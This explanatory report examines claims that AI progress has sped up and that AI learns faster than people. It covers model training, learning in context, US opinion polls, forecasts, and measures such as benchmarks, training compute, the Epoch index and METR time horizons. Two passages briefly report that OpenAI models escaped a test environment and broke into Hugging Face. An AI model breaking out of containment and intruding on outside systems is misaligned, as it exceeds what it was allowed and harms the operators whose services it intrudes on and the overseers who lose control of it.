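# Has AI progress sped up, and does AI now learn faster than people? How to judge the claims

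## Three claims that are often run together

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. Most of the current debate about the speed of AI progress is about large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which produce text or computer code on request. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

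Three claims about AI spread widely in 2026, each linked to a different piece of news. The first is that AI progress has become faster. In November the research organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. The second is that AI now learns faster than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an OpenAI model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games, in one of two test set-ups. The third is that a singularity has begun. "Singularity" is a disputed term for a point at which AI-driven change becomes self-propelling, extremely fast or impossible to foresee.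 Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, lists Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the people who declared the singularity under way.

All three claims are about speed, so people who accept one can easily make the mistake of inferring the others from it.

A librarian has read several thousand books. She read fifty a year while she was working, and in her first year of retirement, with twice the free hours, she reads a hundred. Her reading has accelerated, but she still reads the same number of pages an hour. Her neighbour has read perhaps a dozen books in his life. When they play a card game that is new to both of them, he plays it well after three rounds and she needs ten. She learns the game more slowly than he does, even though she knows far more and her knowledge is growing faster than it used to. His quickness at cards doesn't show acceleration either, since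 he may have picked up games at that speed since he was a boy.

The singularity also has a counterpart in the reader example. Suppose each book made her a slightly faster reader, so that she finished the next one sooner and became faster again. That would be a self-propelling process. Her doubled total is not evidence of it, because the extra hours came from her retirement and not from the books. In AI, more chips, money or staff could have the same effect as her retirement. Even a real self-propelling process might be slow, if each book saved her only a few seconds on the next. Some definitions of the singularity include very fast change, so anyone who uses one of them is making the first claim as well as the third. But even under those definitions the first claim does not imply the third, because progress can be faster than last year without being extremely fast.

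### Level, rate and change of rate

A level is where something stands at one moment. A rate is how much it changes in a given time, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. You need one measurement to establish a level, two at different dates to establish a rate, and at least three to establish acceleration, because you have to compare a later rate with an earlier one.

Measurements of AI progress mostly come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the tasks might be to repair a few hundred faulty programs, with one point for each repair that passes the tests. Researchers give the same tasks to many models and compare the scores. The table below shows scores for three hypothetical families of models, each starting at 100 on a scale with no upper limit.

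| Invented family | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| Fast, then faster | 10 | 10 | 20 | 140 |
| Slow but accelerating | 1 | 2 | 4 | 107 |

Gaining 10 points a year for three years is fast progress, but it isn't acceleration. With gains of 10, 10 and then 20 points, progress accelerates in the third year. The slow family accelerates throughout and still ends far behind the other two. A record score therefore doesn't show whether progress has sped up, because gains of 10, 10 and then 2 points would also end in a record even though progress had slowed.

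Quantities that grow by multiplication need a different rule. If a quantity goes from 100 to 200 to 400 to 800 over three years, its yearly gains rise (100, 200, 400), but it doubles every year. People who work with such quantities call this steady exponential growth. They say growth is accelerating only when the growth factor rises, which means the doubling time gets shorter. The same series can count as accelerating under one convention and steady under the other, so an analyst has to pick the convention before looking at the numbers.

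Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. The growth factor rose each time, so revenue accelerated even by the stricter rule. Todd attributes this mostly to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth moved towards tenfold.

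Suppose one company starts at 9 and triples every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their total goes from 10 to 37, then to 181, then to 1,243, growing by factors of about 3.7, 4.9 and 6.9. The total's growth rate rises even though each company's growth rate stays the same. A score that averages over many laboratories or many kinds of task can behave in the same way.

### How a language model comes to be

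What "learning" means for a machine depends on how developers make it. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, with a fixed procedure for calculating with them. A single weight is an ordinary number; Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180 and 0.191 as examples. Each weight sets how strongly one small step of the calculation influences another.

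Training is the process that sets the weights. The first and largest part is pre-training on text. The model receives a passage with the next word missing and calculates a probability for every possible word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights so that the model would have given that word a slightly higher probability. Each adjustment achieves almost nothing by itself, so training requires a great many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes runs over billions or trillions of examples, which take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next word correctly across so much text requires weights that capture grammar, facts and much of how arguments and programs are structured.

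The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following a user's requests. Developers then refine it, partly through further imitation, using smaller collections of example answers, and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, each answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the result is correct or the program runs. Because the reward depends on the outcome, the model can be rewarded for using a method that appeared in none of the examples it imitated.

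Reinforcement learning is also the main method for training reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such training immediately answered "sugar cube" and interpreted the clues to fit that answer. A reasoning model wrote out the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

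The extra working uses computing power when the model is run, and the amount makes a large difference to results. In one of its set-ups, ARC Prize measured the same GPT-6 Astra at 17.5% on a low reasoning setting and 62.7% on the highest. Two benchmark scores from different years may therefore differ because the later model is better, because it had longer to work, or both. The harness, the software around a model in a test, also affects results because it determines what the model sees, remembers and can do.

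When a person types a request, a trained model uses its existing weights to produce an answer. In ordinary products, the weights don't change, however many requests the model handles. Developers do issue updates, and Bengio and colleagues describe how developers train an existing model further on newer material instead of starting from scratch. But this is a new round of training that the developer starts, and users get a new version when it ends.

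### Three places where learning may occur

When a language model learns something, we have to ask whether it did so during training or while in use. We don't ask this about people because their learning is continuous. A clerk still knows on Tuesday most of what she learned on Monday.

Training is the first place. It changes the weights, the change lasts, and everyone who uses that version gets the benefit.

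The second is the model's current input, or context. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game and a record of five hands, the model may well play the sixth hand better than it would have played the first. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task by using material in the current input. The model's weights don't change, so the improvement is gone in a new conversation without that material. Engineers can prolong the effect with software that saves notes and adds them to later inputs, but the input has a limited length, so saved notes leave less room for new material.

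During a long task, the record of a model's earlier steps stays in its input and shapes the later ones, and the model can get markedly better at an unfamiliar problem as it works. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026) says of the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that the model was identical afterwards and had learned nothing from what it did. That is right about the weights, but it leaves out any learning during the task.

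The third place is during use, when experience on the job changes the model and the change lasts. When this happens repeatedly without loss of earlier skills, researchers call it continual learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) objects that the field has mostly treated continual learning as a matter of managing context and preventing forgetting, and instead emphasizes growing competence as the world changes. AI products mostly lack continual learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared working with current AI to having a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

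*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares the second and third places experimentally. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of related jobs, such as 22 faults in one body of software or 44 broken queries to one database, with 109 jobs in all across four such settings. The model made sixteen attempts at each new job, which the researchers scored before it could adapt to that job, so any gain had to come from earlier jobs. Its average success rate was 28.8% when it started afresh every time, and 49.4% when its input included records of its past attempts, using the best method of choosing which to keep. The rate rose to 51.6% when the researchers also let reinforcement learning adjust the weights along the way.

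Most of the improvement thus came from context alone. The weight changes added little to the average, though they added something under each of the four methods the team tried for choosing records. When the model had past attempts to copy from, it often skipped inspecting the current job, and the added training seems to have restored much of that checking. These results come from one small model on a narrow range of work, and the split between context and weight changes might be different for a frontier model.

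Developers keep the weights fixed for technical and administrative reasons, even if lasting change can help. New training tends to overwrite old behaviour, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) adds that a model can recite a fact newly written into its weights more easily than it can use it. On the administrative side, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model if those weights change.

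Researchers are working on ways around this. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a Google research method in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has learned into its lasting weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them itself and gained up to 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

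Progress from year to year is measured by comparing models, each with its own weights, so it could speed up even if no model ever kept anything from use. The result of a comparison with people depends on which of the three places is considered. Counting the words of text in training measures something different from counting the moves a model needs in a new game, and the two counts can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model learns faster than people. A self-propelling process could run through models that rewrite themselves, but it could also run through models that help developers train their successors while every model's weights stay fixed in use.

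### The order of work

The first step in judging a claim is to state it in a form that could turn out false. The Week reports that the scientist Gary Marcus complained of the executives that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". "AI is speeding up" is also undefined, but it can be tested if it is restated as "the best score on this scale rose by more points in the past year than in either of the two years before".

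The next step is to choose a measure. This should happen before anyone looks at the results, because with enough benchmarks it is easy to find one that shows what one hoped to see. The step after that is to test whether the rate changed by more than the measurements ordinarily vary. There is a cause to look for only if it did, and the candidates include more computing power, more people, better methods, a shift in the mixture and help from AI itself. The comparison with people comes last and needs its own measure, because a score for how much a model can do doesn't show how much experience it took to reach that level.

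## What people believe about the pace, and why impressions differ

Most people base their opinion of the pace of AI on the products they use and the news they read, and hardly any have measured it. Pollsters asked Americans about the pace repeatedly in 2026, and two of their questions are easy to mix up. People who answer "Is AI moving too fast?" are judging what would be good as well as how fast AI is moving, while people who answer "When will AI match people?" are making a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong.

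### Is AI moving too fast?

Almost two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and that share barely moved during 2026. In the newest poll, conducted in September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll with The Economist at the start of June. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports about 60% for January, but Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI, not its development.

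| Fieldwork in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | Fox News |
| 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | Pew Research Center |
| 29 May–1 June | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | YouGov |
| 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | about 25% | 8% | Labow |

The January and September polls each have a sampling error of about three points, so the differences in the "too fast" column mean very little. The other columns depend more on which answers each poll offered. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, some of whom would probably otherwise have chosen "about right". TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives a "too fast" figure of 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, but the same pollster's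 figure fell to 65% within a few weeks. A change in AI itself seems unlikely to explain that drop.

The share of people who say AI is developing "too fast" has risen since 2023 by more than sampling can explain. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% said so that year in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey as nationally representative and repeated over time.

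But the share of people who answer "too fast" can rise even if AI has not sped up, because the answer also depends on how fast they think AI should develop. The split between the parties suggests that this view does change, since Democrats and Republicans saw the same technology and their answers moved apart. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too fast", compared with 76% and 54% in the September poll. Different pollsters ran the two polls, so some of that widening may come from their methods. Politics may also have influenced the answers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) recounts that by September the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one.

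Some polls ask how fast people want AI to develop. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month, also found that many wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop. These preferences don't show how fast AI is progressing.

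An earlier Quinnipiac poll came closer by asking 1,397 adults, from 19 to 23 March, whether the pace of AI development was faster than they expected, not as fast, or about as fast. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% answered faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. But nobody recorded what they had expected. If someone always expects AI to gain 5 points a year on some scale, and it gains 10 every year, they will truthfully answer "faster than I expected" each year even though the pace hasn't changed.

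### When do people expect AI to match them?

Forecasts of AI progress usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the median estimates among US adults were 2 years until AGI, 5 years until human-level AI and 5 years until superintelligence, which means AI well beyond human ability. These medians put AGI in about 2025 and the other two in about 2028.

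The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly runs surveys about AI, got a very different picture by asking about a concrete measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR usually quotes the horizon for 50% success, but the institute asked about 80%, a stricter standard that gives shorter horizons. It surveyed experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

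Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives each group's median answer to two questions. The first was how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, given that it was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. The second was when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The last column below, calculated from these medians, shows how quickly the horizon would have to double to grow from the end-of-2026 forecast to eight hours by the forecast year.

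| Group | Horizon expected at end of 2026 | Year expected for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 2.5 to 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

The groups nearly agree about 2026. All of them expected the horizon to double, or slightly more, in the roughly eight months that remained. They disagree about what happens after that. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so the public's two medians are consistent only if progress slows very sharply at the start of 2027. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, but a smaller one. These comparisons call for some caution, because a group's medians on two questions need not come from the same people, and very unsure forecasters often give later dates. Still, many people probably based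 their answer to the near question on the 1.5-hour figure and their answer to the distant one on a general feeling about how long such things take.

The AIMS and Forecasting Research Institute results also seem inconsistent. If the public expected superintelligence by about 2028, it should not expect to wait until 2037 for a model that can handle a day's programming, which is a much easier task. The surveys used different samples three years apart, and people may have become more cautious, but the wording seems a likelier explanation for most of the gap. People know "superintelligence" from films and headlines and can take it to mean almost anything, whereas eight hours of expert work at 80% success leaves much less room for interpretation.

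Definitions matter just as much among people who follow AI for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On that definition, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but news reports tend to leave out that assumption. Combining the experts' two numbers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the chance doesn't reach 50% until after 2050.

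Some people thought in December 2025 that AGI was already here. *The unseen acceleration* (2025), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball suggesting, half in jest, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI when it ran inside the programming tool Claude Code. Another commentator called it AGI because it was a computer that could use a computer. Transformer considered this an overstatement. Ball and an expert who expects AGI in 2050 could still agree on everything Claude Opus 4.5 could do, because they may define AGI differently.

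Comparisons between the public and specialists are often misleading because surveys define advanced AI differently. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* compares an older survey of the American public with forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016, but warns that the researchers had a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years, and "AGI-like" is an even looser term. The gap between that result and the AI experts' 2050 median doesn't by itself show that national-security officials are more impressed by AI than the experts are.

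### Why impressions differ

In October 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI division, wrote that people disagree so much about what AI can do because they have used different systems. He estimated that about 6 billion people have barely touched a language model, while between 1 and 2 billion use free tools for looking things up and for writing. Around 20 million professionals, mostly in programming and mathematics, use the best models anyone can buy, and some 5,000 people have internal access to systems that AI companies have not released. According to ilSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, he meant these numbers as rough estimates, and they are not based on a survey.

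According to Karpathy, quoted in Business Today, most professionals still see "only a modest uplift", while a small group is "experiencing the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He may be overrating what his own group sees, since those people work where AI is strongest and many of them have a stake in its success. It is easier to check how people outside that group use AI, at least in the US. Pew found in February that 51% of adults used no chatbot and 24% used one every day. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, the most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

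AI progress is hard to see in a chatbot. A model from two years ago can already suggest a good film for this evening, so the answer from a much better model will not seem much different. Transformer cites a news report that OpenAI had found that improving its models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. The large gains of 2025 were in coding agents, which write and test software over many steps with little supervision, and most people never use them.

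Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, similarly distinguishes people who use AI as an unusually fluent search bar from people who give it whole jobs. He also describes an author who was discussing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with writers online when someone asked who Anthropic was.

Quinnipiac's March figures fit this account. When asked how much AI affected their day-to-day lives, 21% of Americans said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all, and those shares had hardly changed since April 2025. Yet half the same sample said AI was moving faster than they had expected. Similarly, in a January Fox poll, 53% of voters said AI had made little difference to their lives, while a clear majority said its use was spreading too quickly. Many of these people must have got their sense of the pace from something other than their own use of AI.

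The timing of releases also distorts impressions of the pace. Suppose a company's staff see its best internal model improve by one point every month, but the company releases models only in January, March and December. Customers see a gain of two points in March and no further change until December, when they see a gain of nine. A columnist could reasonably report stagnation in November and a leap in December, even though the model improved at the same rate all year.

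News has a similar effect, because it reports single events without showing the rate of progress. Karpathy's post mentions 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had just made public. Readers learn how much the company had ready to publish, but not how many such manuscripts its models could have written a year earlier. People also draw conclusions about jobs from such news. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, complains in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the public tends to take rising benchmark scores to mean that AI agents are about to take everyone's job.

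Major events don't always change overall opinion much, however. Between February and September 2026, Americans heard about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and company leaders asking for a slowdown, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast only rose from 63% to 64%.

### The slowdown that people saw in 2025

Much of the public discussion of AI in 2025 was about whether progress was running out. *AI skeptics and AI boosters are both wrong*, published by Understanding AI in October 2025, describes part of the sceptical case. Gary Marcus had cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilot projects found little or no return, and he urged companies to build narrow, specialised tools instead. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Patel, Karpathy said that people did not yet employ AI agents as they would an intern because "they just don't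 work", and that fixing this would take about ten years.

The MIT figure describes how much companies had gained from AI by a certain date, and Karpathy's complaint was about how far agents still fell short of an employee. Neither is about the rate of progress, so both could be correct in a year of rapid improvement.

The measurements from that year do show rapid improvement. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, collected several of them in October:

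- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in more than 100 fields, the best models went from about 5% correct at the start of the year to about 25%.
- On FrontierMath, whose problems take specialists hours or days, they went from about 10% to about 25%.
- On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, they went from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%.

In the last of these, the share of wrong answers fell by two fifths, from 25% to 15%, even though the gain looks the smallest.

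Bengio and colleagues also report evidence that supports the sceptics. Models still succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, and the effects on the labour market as a whole were limited. Someone running a call centre in 2025 could fairly have concluded that AI was making no progress there, but would have been wrong to conclude the same about AI in general. Bengio and colleagues suggest that habit also shaped impressions, because people took new abilities for granted so quickly that those which would have been startling a year earlier became "footnotes in product updates".

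Karpathy's impression changed a good deal over the following year. In his October 2026 post, he said that work that would once have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years now took weeks, and that less than a year earlier he had still been typing his code by hand. Because he is an expert comparing the same kind of work at two dates, his account is decent evidence that AI got better at that work. It is much weaker evidence about occupations where no one can check results automatically. It also can't show that progress sped up, because it covers only one year's change.

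A gain measured over one year doesn't show whether progress has sped up, and this applies to the figures under Transformer's headline about an "unseen acceleration". Its main figures are two time horizons at 50% success, 41 minutes for the best model at the end of 2024 and 2 hours 53 minutes for the best that METR had tested a year later. That is a 4.2-fold increase, or a doubling a little less than every six months, so progress on this measure had not stalled. Whether it had sped up depends on the rate in 2024. 2025 was an acceleration if the horizon had been doubling every eight months the year before, but a slowdown if it had been doubling every four.

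## Choose a measure of progress over the past decade

No single measure of AI capability covers the past ten years. In 2016 the best-known AI systems played Go or labelled photographs, and a test written for them would measure very little of what a model that writes software in 2026 can do. The options for describing the whole decade are scores on single benchmarks, the amount of compute used to train the models, an index that merges many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. They start in different years, and each is misleading in a different way.

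### Scores on single benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. It is the easiest measure to understand and usually the first to stop being useful. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, is a typical example. The first program its creators tried scored 51 out of 100, and by late 2018 Google's BERT scored 93, slightly above the human score of 91. After that, SQuAD could measure very little further progress. Researchers moved on to harder tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023.

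Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark can't separate two models that both score 0% or both score 100%, even if one is better than the other. It can only separate models that score somewhere in between, and models now pass through that range quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, adds that models are reaching the top of benchmarks faster and faster, which leaves no good way to compare models as far apart in ability as GPT-2 and o1.

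Two tests designed to be very hard show how fast this can happen. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025, the best models had single-digit scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about fourteen months later, in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A chart of Tier 4 scores will now stay flat however fast models improve.

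Those two Tier 4 scores also come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model can get very different scores even on an unchanged test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark, which raises its score on that benchmark more than it improves its general ability.

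### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. It is the only one of the four measures that runs through the whole decade, since it applies equally well to a Go program and a chatbot. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and its training used about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

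*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Over ten years, threefold growth multiplies compute by about 59,000 and fourfold growth by about 1,050,000, so a modest difference in the yearly rate becomes an eighteenfold difference over the decade. If compute has grown at these rates since GPT-3 in 2020, the largest training runs of 2026 should use between 2 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. This extrapolation is hard to check because companies now rarely publish the numbers used in the formula.

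The main weakness of training compute as a measure is that it counts the resources used to train a model, while most claims about progress are about what models can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model trained in 2026 with the same compute as a 2024 model would match a 2024 model trained with 36 times as much. A chart of training compute would show no progress between the two models trained with equal compute. Training compute also leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses while it answers.

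### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the short life of single benchmarks by joining many of them into one scale. Every model gets one number, its capability. Every benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The result is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores flatten out near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it.

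The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from hard to easy as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Epoch expects a model with a capability score of 140 to get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 to get 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so at a steady rate of progress, models would do it almost three times as fast on ARC-AGI.

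To see how the index compares models that never took the same test, suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each with a slope of 0.1, and set the difficulty of Easy at 100. Three invented models get these scores:

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 100 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 140 |

Solving the formula for capability gives

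capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

The old model scores 50% on Easy, so its capability is 100. The middle model's 88% on Easy puts it 20 points above that test, at 120. Its 27% on Hard puts it 10 points below that test, so Hard's difficulty is 130. The new model is 10 points above Hard, at 140, which is 40 points above the old model, even though the two have no test in common.

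The result in this example depends on the middle model, so if its score on Hard was a fluke, the estimate of the new model's capability is wrong too. The real index has many more links. It joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models when Epoch AI described the method in late 2025. Epoch has to estimate the slopes from the same data, so it fits all the numbers together and reports a range for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

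The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. The formula would predict the same scores if Epoch added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The current index only covers models released since the start of 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130 (Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026). Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), went back as far as GPT-3. It estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had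 improved on GPT-3, though many users felt the reverse. The paper gives sparse data on the early models as one possible explanation for the difference, which seems a good reason not to rely on the estimate.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee splits the index by subject, and GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 despite a lower overall score. Scores for old models can also change, because Epoch refits all the scores when new results arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later comparison.

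A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job, either. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The time horizon

The time horizon measures capability in hours of human work. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

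chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task time)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the horizon replacing capability and human time replacing difficulty. When the human time for a task equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success.

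For an invented model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1, the odds of success (successes per failure) are 120 divided by the task time in minutes, so they halve when the task time doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
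| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 2, the odds of success would be 120 divided by the task time in minutes, then squared. The odds would be 4 to 1 at 60 minutes, making that the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon would stay at 120 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same horizon at one success rate and very different horizons at the other, so anyone who quotes a horizon should say which one it is.

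People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. A model with that horizon may still fail at things a person does in less than two hours. The invented model above fails one in five of the tasks that take a person half an hour, and all of those tasks are of a kind that METR chose.

The series begins with models from 2019, whose horizons were only seconds long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper, gives about 110 minutes for o3. By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too short to measure the newest models. The longest task in METR's original set took people about 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and it warned that any estimate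 above that level was unreliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when a task needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is weak evidence of how well models do work that needs judgment.

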